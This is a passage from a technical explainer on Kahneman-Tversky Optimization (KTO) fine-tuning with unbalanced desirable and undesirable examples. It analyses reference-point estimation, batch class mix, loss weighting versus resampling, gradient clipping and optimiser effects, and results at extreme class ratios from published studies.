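No published experiment appears to have tested this calculation directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report how z0 changed with the class ratio in their unbalanced runs. In their best-known unbalanced experiment, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples, which left a desirable-to-undesirable ratio of 1:10, and the model still did at least as well as its counterpart trained with DPO. Clamping should protect the rare class at that ratio, so this result is only weak evidence that training would also work at 10:1.

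The search for the best loss weights offers indirect evidence against a large effect. If desirable examples dominated whenever undesirable ones were rare, the undesirable examples should have needed more weight than would offset their smaller number, which means an effective ratio below 1. The best ratio was never below 1, even when undesirable examples were rare. This evidence is weak because it does not show how large z0 became, but it gives no sign that the worst case occurred.

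There is also a theoretical reason to expect a lower z0 at 10:1. If the responses in the estimate came from the reference model and had their proper prompts, their average log-ratio could not be above zero in expectation, because making some responses more likely makes others less likely. Training data that resembles the reference model's own output should therefore raise z0 less than carefully written answers in a style the model is learning. Training may also teach the model to fit each response more closely to its prompt, and good answers paired with the wrong prompts may then become less likely.

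Developers can check the effect in their own runs. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, its trainer logs `kl`, the average estimate used as the reference point. It also logs `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`, the average implied rewards of the two classes, already multiplied by β. Subtracting β times `kl` from each reward gives the average position of each class on the saturation curve. In the worst case at 10:1, the logged rewards would be 2 and −2 and `kl` would be 16.4, which gives positions of 0.36 and −3.64. These averages can hide a few examples still close to the reference point, but a large difference between the two classes' distances from it would be a warning.

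### Fixing the reference point at zero

The simplest way to make z0 independent of the class ratio is to set it to zero. In the calculation above, both classes then have a factor of 0.105 at 1:10 and at 10:1, and weights based on the counts keep the classes balanced. Hugging Face's trainer has a loss called `apo_zero_unpaired` that leaves out the KL term. Hugging Face recommends this loss when the desirable responses are better than what the model normally writes.

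Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO with z0 fixed at zero on UltraFeedback, using equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The BBH score fell from 52.6 to 49.0, and the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 49.5. Scores on the other four benchmarks also fell, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points. On BBH and GSM8K, the model still scored higher than it did before KTO training or when trained with DPO.

The drop on GSM8K may be only eight problems, so much of it could be chance. But all six scores moved in the same direction, which makes a small real benefit from estimating z0 more likely. The starting model had also been fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat, and Ethayarajh and colleagues advise against setting z0 to zero in that case.

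None of this settles how to handle unbalanced data. At 10:1, fixing z0 at zero loses any benefit of estimating it but avoids the imbalance that the estimate may cause. The experiment measured only the lost benefit. At 1:10, the estimate may be zero most of the time anyway, so fixing it at zero should change less.

### Using the batch mean

Jindal and colleagues could not use the standard estimate for their diffusion language model, because finding the exact probability of a response takes too much computation. Their method, ELBO-KTO, replaces each log-probability with a lower bound estimated by random sampling. Its reference point is the average implied reward of the responses in the batch, each paired with its own prompt. This average is not clamped, and it requires no extra passes through the model.

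Jindal and colleagues compared this batch mean with no baseline at all, which amounts to z0 = 0. They measured the win rate against the original model, as judged by another language model:

| β | Learning rate | No baseline | Batch mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.63% | 65.90% | 5.27 points |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.40% | 64.73% | 7.33 points |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.46% | 64.80% | 9.34 points |

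The 90% confidence interval for the paper's main result on this dataset was about two points either way, so these gains are probably not due to the choice of test prompts. The gain was larger with a higher β, which makes the loss saturate sooner, and larger again with a higher learning rate, which tends to move rewards further. This fits the paper's explanation that a baseline keeps examples on the steep part of the curve. But the paper tested only three settings, and the data came from preference pairs, so the classes were roughly equal. The noise in the paper's probability estimates may also make a baseline more useful than it would be for an ordinary language model.

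With unequal classes, a batch mean has a simple disadvantage. Let G be the difference between the average reward of desirable and undesirable responses. Each class's average distance from the batch mean is then

G · n_U / (n_D + n_U) for desirable responses

G · n_D / (n_D + n_U) for undesirable responses

Each class's distance from the mean is proportional to the size of the other class. At a 10:1 ratio of desirable to undesirable examples, the mean is ten times closer to the desirable responses than to the undesirable ones, and at 1:10 the reverse is true. The rarer class saturates sooner in both cases. Because ELBO-KTO uses matched pairs, this does not depend on how rewards carry over to the wrong prompts.

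The effect is small at first but grows quickly as the classes separate. At 10:1 with β = 0.1, a desirable example gets 1.2 times the gradient factor of an undesirable one when the classes differ by 10 nats, 2.1 times at 20 nats, 9.7 times at 40 nats and 55 times at 60 nats. Count-based weights may therefore work well early in training and fail later. A lower β delays this, since a difference of 40 nats at β = 0.05 has the same effect as 20 nats at β = 0.1.

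Jindal and colleagues prove that, among baselines shared by a whole batch, the batch mean minimises the variance that random sampling adds to the centred rewards. The proof does not address class balance. It also shows that adding a fixed constant to the baseline leaves this variance unchanged, so low variance is no reason to keep the reference point close to the larger class. When they trained on unequal classes, they set the weights to offset the difference in counts exactly. They reported win rates but not the position of the baseline.

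### Reference points that do not depend on the ratio

A reference point can use the batch's rewards without depending on the class ratio. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a form of KTO that sets the reference point to the average reward of the preferred responses alone. Desirable examples then stay near the steep part of the curve at any class ratio, while undesirable ones move away from it as training succeeds. This form also uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, which makes saturation much rarer. A difference of 40 nats over 200 tokens is 0.2 per token, which barely changes the gradient at β = 0.1.

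Another option is to average the rewards of each class separately and use the midpoint of the two averages as the reference point. Both classes would then be equally far from it on average, and a reward shift common to both would cancel out. Binary Classifier Optimization, a related loss, also subtracts a shift from its rewards. Computing the midpoint requires both classes in the batch, or a running average for each.

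For rewards of +20 and −20, summed log-probabilities, β = 0.1 and weights that offset the counts, the desirable share of the pull would be:

| Reference point | Share at 1:10 | Share at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO estimate, worst case | 50% | 91% |
| Fixed at zero | 50% | 50% |
| Batch mean, unclamped | 9% | 91% |
| Mean of desirable responses | 93% | 93% |
| Midpoint of the class means | 50% | 50% |

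The midpoint and the fixed zero agree here only because the rewards are symmetric. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the rewards of both classes can fall when the learning rate is too high. If desirable responses are at −20 and undesirable ones at −60, the midpoint is −40, so the desirable responses are 20 nats above the reference point even though they have become less likely. With a fixed zero, they are 20 nats below it. The factor for desirable examples is 0.105 either way, but the factor for undesirable examples is 0.105 under the midpoint and 0.0025 under the fixed zero. With count-based weights, the fixed zero would give desirable examples 98% of the pull, which is probably what a developer would want when good responses are losing probability.

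## Rare examples in small batches

Loss weights that offset the unequal class counts balance desirable and undesirable examples over a full pass through the data. But the optimiser updates the model after every batch, and a batch of a few dozen examples may contain several examples from the rarer class or none, so the balance holds only on average. The larger the weight on a rare example, the more each update depends on whether the batch contains one.

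### The class mix of a single batch

Ethayarajh and colleagues used an effective batch size of 32 examples per update in all their experiments, and they recommend batch sizes between 8 and 128. The table below gives the chance that a random batch of 32 contains a given number of desirable examples, and the share of the initial pull that comes from those examples. The weights balance the classes overall, with λ_U = 1 and λ_D equal to 10 at a class ratio of 1:10 and 100 at 1:100.

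| Desirable examples in batch | Chance at 1:10 | Their share at 1:10 | Chance at 1:100 | Their share at 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| 1 | 15% | 24% | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 23% | 40% | 4% | 87% |
| 3 | 23% | 51% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 4 | 17% | 59% | under 0.1% | 93% |
| 5 or more | 16% | 65% or more | under 0.1% | 95% or more |

At 1:10, the desirable share is below 40% or above 60% in more than a third of batches. At 1:100, no batch comes close to balance. Nearly three-quarters contain only undesirable examples, and in most of the others, a single desirable example has about three times the combined weight of the 31 undesirable ones.

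Batches also differ in their total weight. Hugging Face's 2025 source code divides the summed loss of a batch by the number of examples, not by the sum of their weights. At 1:100, a batch with one desirable example therefore has about four times the total weight of a batch with none (131 against 32), and this difference keeps the classes balanced over the whole run. If a developer wrote a custom loss that divided by the sum of the weights, the desirable examples' average share of the weight would fall to 46% at 1:10 and to 21% at 1:100.

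Larger batches solve the problem when the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples is 1:10, but only reduce it at 1:100. With 8 examples per batch, the chance of having no desirable one is 47% at 1:10 and 92% at 1:100. With 128 per batch, it is almost zero at 1:10 but still 28% at 1:100.

Training can evidently tolerate some of this noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples, and the model still matched or beat its DPO counterpart, even though about one batch in twenty would have had no desirable examples, assuming random batches. They did not test any ratio near 1:100.

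### Effective sample size

A standard measure of how much noise unequal weights add is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each example. It gives the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average, provided that the examples are independent and equally variable. With equal weights, it is simply the number of examples.

A dataset might have 1,000 undesirable examples, each with a weight of 1. At a 1:10 ratio of desirable to undesirable examples, it also has 100 desirable examples, each with a weight of 10. The weights sum to 2,000 and their squares sum to 11,000, so the effective sample size of the 1,100 examples is about 364 (2,000²/11,000). At 1:100, there are 10 desirable examples, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size of the 1,010 examples is about 40.

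For weights that exactly offset the counts, the formula simplifies to

4 n_D n_U / (n_D + n_U)

which can never exceed four times the size of the smaller class. With 100 desirable examples, raising the number of undesirable ones from 1,000 to a million raises the effective sample size only from 364 to 400.

By the same calculation, at 1:100, a batch of 32 with one desirable example has an effective sample size of 1.7. The direction of the update depends almost entirely on that one response, including its quirks of wording and any error in its label.

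Effective sample size measures the noise in an average and ignores what the examples contain, so a value of 40 does not mean that the model learns only as much as it would from 40 examples. A thousand undesirable responses may cover many different mistakes, all of which contribute to training, while the model learns little more from ten near-identical desirable responses than from one. A higher value also does not make a training set better. Equal weights at 1:10 give the maximum of 1,100, but they change the balance, so that desirable examples have 9% of the total weight.

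The effective sample size also changes during training, because each example's loss weight is multiplied by a gradient factor that shrinks as the example saturates. Suppose that, with a 1:10 ratio, training has pushed the undesirable examples to βz = −2 while the desirable ones remain at 0. The effective sample size then falls from 364 to 198, although the loss weights have not changed.

### Noise from estimated likelihoods

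Jindal and colleagues prove bounds on the bias and variance in ELBO-KTO, their method for diffusion language models. The bound on the bias of the loss is proportional to the larger of the two class weights, λ_D and λ_U. The bounds on the variance of the loss and of the gradient are proportional to the square of that weight, so raising λ_D from 1 to 10 multiplies them by 100.

These bounds apply to the noise from the random sampling that ELBO-KTO uses to estimate each response's likelihood. They treat the batch as fixed, so they do not cover the chance of drawing too many or too few rare examples. An ordinary language model computes likelihoods exactly, so it does not have this noise.

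They are also upper limits, and probably loose ones on unbalanced data, because they apply the largest weight to every example. If the sampling noise is independent between examples, its contribution to the gradient depends on the average squared weight. At 1:10 with λ_D = 10, that average is 10, compared with 100 if every example had the largest weight.

Jindal and colleagues used balancing weights and batches of only 8 in their unbalanced runs, so some of the quality lost by removing desirable examples may come from noisier updates. But uneven batches alone can't explain why desirable examples mattered more, because removing undesirable examples makes batches just as uneven and reduced quality much less.

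### Gradient clipping

By default, Hugging Face's trainer clips (scales down) any gradient whose norm exceeds 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a limit of 10 in the sweeps that led to their recommended settings.

Clipping tends to affect exactly the batches that contain a heavily weighted example. At 1:100 with λ_D = 100, one desirable example makes a batch's gradient norm about 4 times larger if the examples' gradients all point the same way, and about 18 times larger if their directions are unrelated. Suppose batches without a desirable example have a norm of 0.5 and the norm grows in proportion to the total weight. A limit of 1.0 then leaves the gradients of those batches unchanged and at least halves the others. Over the whole run, the desirable examples' share of the influence on training drops from one half to one third, although λ_D n_D still equals λ_U n_U. Raising λ_D further would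 help little, because clipping would remove most of the increase.

A developer can check for this in the logged `grad_norm`, which Hugging Face's trainer records before clipping. The trainer logs every 10 steps by default, but logging every step for a while will show whether the large values coincide with rare examples. If they do, she can raise the clipping limit or scale both weights down. For example, reducing λ_D from 100 to 1 and λ_U from 1 to 0.01 makes every gradient a hundred times smaller, so clipping rarely applies.

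### AdamW and the learning rate

Scaling both weights down by the same factor has little effect because AdamW largely cancels that factor. For each parameter, AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The cancellation is not exact because the denominator also includes a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in Hugging Face's trainer. In a model with billions of parameters, some gradients may be small enough for the constant to matter.

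AdamW does not cancel the ratio of the two weights, because the ratio changes the direction of the average gradient. But AdamW divides each update by the typical gradient size, which balancing weights raise by a factor of √λ_D when differences between batches dominate the squared gradients. At 1:100, λ_D is 100, so this divisor is ten times larger than in an unweighted run. A desirable example then moves the model about ten times as far as it would without weights, rather than a hundred times, and an undesirable example moves it a tenth as far.

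AdamW's averaging also smooths some of the unevenness between batches. With the default settings, the average gradient reflects roughly the last ten batches. With 32 examples per batch and one desirable example per 100 undesirable ones, those ten batches contain about three desirable examples. The average of the squared gradient covers about a thousand batches, so a single rare example barely changes the update's denominator. Jindal and colleagues shortened this second average to about 20 batches. A rare example then noticeably increases the denominator of its own update, which limits the update's size, like mild clipping.

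A lower learning rate reduces the noise further, because each batch changes the model less and the overall change reflects more examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with AdamW. Hugging Face sets a lower default of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and advises against exceeding it for most models at β = 0.1. Neither source gives a separate value for unbalanced data. When a few examples carry large weights, the lower value seems safer to start with, with more passes through the data if the model learns too slowly.

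### Gradient accumulation

Developers who lack the memory for large batches can use gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several microbatches before each update. Four microbatches of 8 are as likely to contain a rare example as one batch of 32. Clipping applies to the accumulated gradient, whose norm varies less than the norms of the microbatch gradients.

However, gradient accumulation does not improve the estimate of the reference point, z0, because the trainer computes it separately for each microbatch. Hugging Face recommends at least 4 examples per step and an effective batch size of 16 to 128, and warns that a large effective batch does not make up for a small per-step one. Its defaults, 8 examples per device and no accumulation, give an effective batch size of 8 on a single device, below the recommended minimum of 16.

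The microbatch size also affects the gradient from a rare undesirable example. Suppose desirable responses have rewards of +20 and undesirable ones −20, β is 0.1, and responses keep their full reward under the wrong prompt. With one undesirable response in a microbatch of 4, z0 is 10 and that response's gradient factor is 0.045. With one in a microbatch of 32, z0 is 18.75 and the factor is 0.020. The factor is larger in the smaller microbatch because the undesirable response lowers its own reference point, z0, more there. This is not a reason to prefer small microbatches, since a z0 averaged over so few responses is noisy in other ways.

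### Whether weights keep their effect

Machine-learning researchers usually call this technique importance weighting, and they have found that its effect can fade. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained several kinds of neural network with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of them gave results indistinguishable from training without weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation also helped restore it.

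Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse this fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. It occurs when the model can separate the training data, which means placing every example on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. Training then keeps moving examples further from the boundary, and the weights affect the boundary's final position less and less.

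In KTO, the gradient of a correctly ranked example far from the reference point shrinks roughly as e^(−β|z|), so a weight of λ has the same effect as moving the example ln(λ)/β closer to the reference point. With β = 0.1, this shift is 23 nats for a weight of 10 and 46 nats for a weight of 100. Shifts of this size matter a great deal when rewards are 20 or 30 nats, but would hardly matter if rewards grew to hundreds of nats.

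KTO runs are usually short, so the loss weights probably keep most of their effect. In the UltraFeedback sweep, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained for one epoch (one pass through the data), and changing λ_D from 1 to 0.5 still lowered the BBH score by 22 points. The effect is more likely to fade when a developer makes many passes over a small dataset, especially as Hugging Face's trainer applies no weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, by default. The weights keep their effect on responses with contradictory labels, because no model can separate them.

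### Repeating, discarding and fixed mixes

Instead of weighting rare examples, a developer can change how often each class appears. She can repeat the rare examples, discard common ones, or fill every batch with a fixed number from each class. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Examples per pass | Uses of each desirable example | Effective sample size | Desirable share of the responses behind z0 |
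|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_D = 10 | 11,000 | 1 | 3,636 | 9% |
| Repeat desirable examples ten times | 20,000 | 10 | 3,636 | 50% |
| Discard 90% of undesirable examples | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Batches of 16 desirable and 16 undesirable | 20,000 | 10 | 3,636 | 50% |

A pass here means using each retained undesirable example once. Ten copies of an example count as one example with a weight of 10 in the effective sample size, because copies are not independent.

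Repetition gives much steadier updates than weighting, because a random batch of 32 then contains about 16 desirable examples, each with a weight of 1. It also increases the computation by about 80%. Both methods multiply the influence of the rare responses by ten, so in theory they carry much the same risk of memorising them. But repetition spreads that influence over many updates, while a weight of 10 applies it all at once. By the tenth copy, the model may already favour the response, in which case saturation has reduced the gradient.

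An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider resampling and reweighting statistically equivalent but show that resampling works better with stochastic gradient methods. They found this advantage in regression, classification and off-policy prediction, a reinforcement learning task, and explain it partly by the stability of the updates.

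A one-parameter model with a quadratic loss illustrates the problem. Suppose an ordinary step removes 5% of the parameter's distance from its best value. A hundred such steps bring it almost all the way there. One step with a weight of 100 moves it five times its starting distance from the best value, so it overshoots and ends up four times as far away as it started. KTO under AdamW is less prone to overshooting, since the slope of its loss has an upper limit and AdamW rescales the steps. The advantage of resampling may therefore be smaller for KTO.

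Developers also have a reason specific to KTO to resample: weights don't change the class mix of each batch, and z0 depends on that mix. In the worst case at a 10:1 ratio, with rewards of +20 and −20, the larger class supplied 91% of the pull despite balancing weights. With equal numbers of both classes in the microbatch, the average log-ratio is zero and each class supplies half. Weighting and repeating examples are therefore not interchangeable in KTO, although they give the same weighted loss when z0 is fixed.

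Discarding common examples has the same effect on z0 and cuts the computation by more than 80%. It removes 82% of the data but reduces the effective sample size by only 45%. That figure doesn't account for the variety in the 9,000 discarded responses. Drawing a new random subset of undesirable examples for each epoch recovers some of that variety without adding computation per epoch.

Fixed mixes remove the remaining variation between batches, and the mix need not be even. At 1:100, a developer could put one desirable and seven undesirable examples in every group of eight and set λ_D to 7. Each desirable example would then appear about 14 times per pass, instead of the 100 under full repetition. A batch of 32 would have an effective sample size of 14, compared with 1.7 for a weighted random batch with one desirable example. This compromise suits very unequal classes, where full repetition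 takes a lot of compute and weights alone make the updates erratic.

After resampling, the weights must be set for the new ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. Repeating the desirable examples ten times while leaving λ_D at 10 gives an effective ratio of 10.

No published experiment appears to compare these methods under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Jindal and colleagues used weights in their unbalanced runs, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded common examples. None reported results for the other method on the same data. For moderate ratios such as 1:10, some evidence supports using weights with batches of 32 or more. The case for resampling is strongest at more extreme ratios, and when undesirable examples are the rare class, but it is based on calculation and on results from other kinds of model.

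### How training libraries build batches

For the standard KTO loss, Hugging Face's trainer has to read the dataset in its stored order because it prepares the mismatched pairs in advance from neighbouring examples, and reordering the examples would break those pairs. In the 2025 source code, when a batch contains only desirable or only undesirable examples, the trainer averages the loss over that class alone and continues without a warning.

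Shuffling the data once before training mixes the classes, but every epoch then repeats the same batches. To vary the batches, a developer can concatenate several differently shuffled copies of the dataset and train on the result for one epoch.

The fixed order also makes it easy to control the class mix. At a ratio of 1:10, placing a desirable example at every eleventh position gives each batch of 32 two or three of them, without repeating examples or changing the trainer. With λ_D = 10, desirable examples then carry 40% of the batch's total weight when there are two and 51% when there are three.

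Repeated examples need care because the trainer pairs each prompt with the preceding response in the batch. If two copies of an example are next to each other, one of the pairs meant to be mismatched will contain a prompt and its own response. In a microbatch containing only copies of one desirable example, z0 would equal that example's reward whenever the reward is positive, so the example would stay at the steepest point of the loss and never saturate. Copies should therefore be at least one microbatch apart.

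Small batches also affect logging. The trainer averages `rewards/chosen` over the desirable examples since the last log entry. With 8 examples per step and an entry every 10 steps, each entry covers 80 examples. At one desirable example per 100 undesirable ones, 45% of entries would include no desirable example, and most of the rest would include only one. A longer logging interval makes these values more useful.

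The README of *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* names a separate data loader for KTO, `UnpairedPreferenceDataLoader`, but does not explain how it mixes desirable and undesirable examples. The simplified loss in the README's tutorial computes a separate reference point for each class, so a batch with only one class still produces a valid loss. The tutorial stresses that this is not the real KTO loss, so developers using the library on unbalanced data should count the labels in a few batches before a long run.

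## Extreme ratios and training on one class

KTO's best-known success with unbalanced data came at a desirable-to-undesirable ratio of 1:10. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, tested it at 1:100 and 100:1, and it failed badly at 1:100. In the most extreme cases, all the examples belong to one class. KTO is then closely related to supervised fine-tuning if the examples are desirable, and is a restrained unlearning method if they are undesirable.

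### Tests at 1:100 and 100:1

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on the preferred responses in Anthropic's HH dialogues. They then split the dataset's roughly 170,000 pairs into single examples, discarded 99% of one class and ran KTO for one epoch. They set β to 0.03, the best value they had found on the full data, and weighted the rare class by 100 to bring the effective ratio to 1. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses.

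| Class ratio | Desirable examples | Undesirable examples | λ_D | λ_U | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | about 1,700 | about 170,000 | 100 | 1 | 22.56% |
| 100:1 | about 170,000 | about 1,700 | 1 | 100 | 48.33% |

At 1:100, the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens.

The 1:100 and 100:1 runs differed in which class was common. Almost every example lowered the probability of a response at 1:100 and raised it at 100:1. The runs had the same number of examples, the same weight on the rare class and, if the order was random, the same 53% chance that a batch of 64 contained no rare example. So neither the size of the dataset nor the noise from very large weights can explain the gap on its own.

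The reference point alone would suggest the opposite, because rare undesirable examples can lose much of their influence as z0 rises, whereas clamping protects rare desirable ones. But when undesirable examples lose their influence, the run is roughly a second round of fine-tuning on good responses, which does little damage, while a run dominated by undesirable examples can destroy abilities the model already had. The initial fine-tuning apparently used all the preferred responses, so the model had probably seen the ones discarded for the 1:100 run before KTO began, but it still collapsed.

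The same fine-tuning makes the 48.33% hard to interpret, since much of it may come from the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared Pythia and Llama models and found that alignment gave virtually no gains over fine-tuning alone up to 7 billion parameters. KTO did no obvious harm at 100:1, but the result doesn't show that the model learned much from 1,700 undesirable examples.

Guo and colleagues suspect overoptimisation at 1:100, where the model moves further from the reference model than is justified by the reduced data. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not fix it. Their own method, PRO, did even worse at first, with a win rate of 5.57%. PRO has a separate setting for how strongly it penalises departures from the reference model, and increasing it raised the win rate to 57.21%, compared with 53.37% for PRO on the full data. The 1:100 data was therefore enough to train this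 model well, at least after a search for the right setting (two neighbouring values gave 35.24% and 52.02%).

These results don't show at what ratio KTO breaks down. It worked at 1:10 on Llama-7B and failed at 1:100 on Pythia-6.9B, but the two experiments also differed in data, β and judge. No published test appears to cover the ratios in between. No one has separated the effect of the ratio from that of the number of desirable examples either, so 17,000 desirable examples at 1:100 might work even though 1,700 did not.

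### Training on desirable examples only

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained with no undesirable examples at all, using the same data for KTO and for supervised fine-tuning and fixing λ_D at 1. The caption of their results doesn't name the model. It gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | KTO, β = 0.1 | KTO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
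| HumanEval | 54.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| BBH | 33.2 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| TydiQA | 25.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.17 | 5.46 | 5.31 |
| Average | 29.7 | 31.1 | 29.6 |

At β = 0.01, every score is within two points of fine-tuning because the two methods have similar gradients. Fine-tuning gives the gradient of log π(y|x) the same coefficient for every response. KTO uses the same gradient for a desirable example, but its coefficient shrinks as βz moves away from zero. If β is small enough, βz stays near zero even for responses that have become much more likely, so the coefficient stays near λ_D β/4. A response 50 nats above the reference point keeps 94% of its initial coefficient at β = 0.01, compared with under 3% at β = 0.1. With a small β, KTO therefore amounts to fine-tuning with the gradient multiplied by a constant, most of which AdamW or RMSProp cancels. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe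 the model as less bound to the reference model when β is small.

At β = 0.1, KTO gives less weight to responses the model has already learned, so it differs more from fine-tuning. It is unclear whether this is an improvement. KTO's higher average comes entirely from GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, KTO averages 34.8 and fine-tuning averages 35.5.

The reference point can also bring KTO closer to fine-tuning, whatever the value of β. If desirable responses keep their full reward when paired with the wrong prompt, z0 rises along with their rewards and few of them saturate. A developer with only desirable examples may therefore gain little from KTO. Fine-tuning is simpler, needs no reference model and gave similar results in the one available comparison.

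### Training on undesirable examples only

Training on an undesirable example lowers the probability of one response, which raises the total probability of the others. In a simple model with one adjustable score per response, a gradient step that lowers one response raises the score of every other response in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest alternatives gain most. Whether this helps depends on how good those alternatives are. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 50%, the correct answer 40% and other wrong answers 10%. If the bad answer's probability falls to zero and the others keep their proportions, the correct answer rises to 80%. If the correct answer starts at 4% and the other wrong answers at 46%, the correct answer rises to only 8%.

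In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so making one response less likely also affects others. Most words in a bad answer are ordinary words that also appear in good answers. In balanced data, desirable examples raise the probability of those words again. Without them, training may suppress ordinary language along with the fault, which is one plausible cause of the meaningless text at 1:100.

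The crudest way to train on undesirable examples is gradient ascent on the fine-tuning loss, which simply reverses the sign of each fine-tuning update. A log-probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can keep lowering it forever at full strength. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of particular content from a trained model, call the resulting breakdown catastrophic collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a replacement, NPO, which takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred response. With r as the implied reward, the loss for one example is

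−(2/β) · log σ(−βr)

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes down a response's probability, relative to the start of training. The KTO values are calculated with z0 set to zero.

| βr | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO, undesirable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Both NPO and KTO nearly stop pushing down the probability of an undesirable response once it has become unlikely enough. If the response has instead become more likely than it was under the reference model, NPO pushes its probability down harder, while KTO has little effect on it.

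This protection depends on β. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out that the NPO loss, unlike gradient ascent, has a lower bound for any finite β. But NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes. KTO on undesirable examples does too, for the same reason that KTO on desirable examples turns into fine-tuning. The pruning paper sets β to 0.9 for NPO. At that value, the push against a response falls to about 1% of its initial strength once the response is 5.6 nats less likely. At KTO's usual β of 0.1, a similar reduction takes more than 50 nats.

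Because KTO doesn't let its reference point, z0, go below zero, z0 will usually stay at zero when all the examples are undesirable. The responses' rewards then fall below z0 until the loss saturates and stops pushing them down. If the reference point were the unclamped batch mean of the rewards, their average difference from it would always be zero, and saturation would no longer stop this.

One ablation gives a rough idea of how much saturation matters. On UltraFeedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's logistic value function with a linear one, which amounts to fine-tuning on desirable responses and gradient ascent on undesirable ones. The BBH score fell to 6.1, compared with 46.3 before training and 52.6 with standard KTO. But GSM8K still rose from 39.0 to 42.0, and AlpacaEval 2 from 6.4 to 10.3. The classes were equal in number, so desirable examples could counteract some of the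 ascent.

Saturation evidently did not protect the model at 1:100, perhaps partly because it acts on each response separately. In a single epoch, each of the 170,000 undesirable examples appears once, and it starts near the steepest part of the curve unless earlier training has already made it less likely. A higher β would make the push on undesirable responses fade sooner, but it would also weaken the pull on desirable responses that have lost probability. At β = 3, the highest value Guo and colleagues tried if they applied both increases to KTO's 0.03, a desirable response 2 nats below the reference point has about 1% of its maximum pull. That may be why raising β didn't help.

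There seems to be no controlled evidence on KTO with undesirable examples alone. Hugging Face says in its documentation that a dataset should in theory contain at least one example of each class, but that some users have succeeded with only one class. It advises a conservative learning rate when all the examples are undesirable, but doesn't give a value or describe those users' results. It generally recommends a rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, lower when β is lower, and more epochs instead of a higher rate when the dataset is small. Guo and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, the bottom of that range, and the model still collapsed at a ratio of 1:100. A low rate is sensible, but a long run can do the same damage in smaller steps.

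A developer with only negative feedback has safer options than a long training run on that feedback alone. She can collect a few thousand good responses, perhaps by having people rate the model's own output, and train on both classes. She can add a fine-tuning loss on good text, which helps the model keep producing ordinary language, although Guo and colleagues object that such additions may compromise what the feedback was meant to teach. Or she can use a loss with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, which worked for PRO.

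### The argument for negative feedback

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that negative feedback is structurally more informative than positive feedback. What counts as a better response depends on the reader, the purpose and many qualities that affect each other, so no finite set of examples can specify it. An error such as a false statement or a forbidden disclosure, however, can be checked on its own, and each new prohibition narrows the set of permitted responses without allowing anything that earlier ones ruled out. After enough prohibitions, almost anything the model might still write is acceptable. Training doesn't need to include good answers because pretraining has already made them likely.

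The paper contains no new experiments. Its strongest support is Negative Sample Reinforcement, which penalises a model's incorrect reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning. According to Cheng, it matches standard reinforcement learning methods on two sets of mathematics problems. This is a success for training on negative feedback, and it fits the 40% example above, because removing wrong answers leaves more probability for the right one when a model often finds it. The result is much weaker evidence about models that rarely produce a good response.

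KTO weights desirable and undesirable examples equally by default, and the recommended interval favours desirable examples. Cheng wrongly reads the weights as loss-averse, and takes this as a sign that negative labels carry more information. In the UltraFeedback sweep, halving λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, lowered the BBH score more than any other change to the weights.

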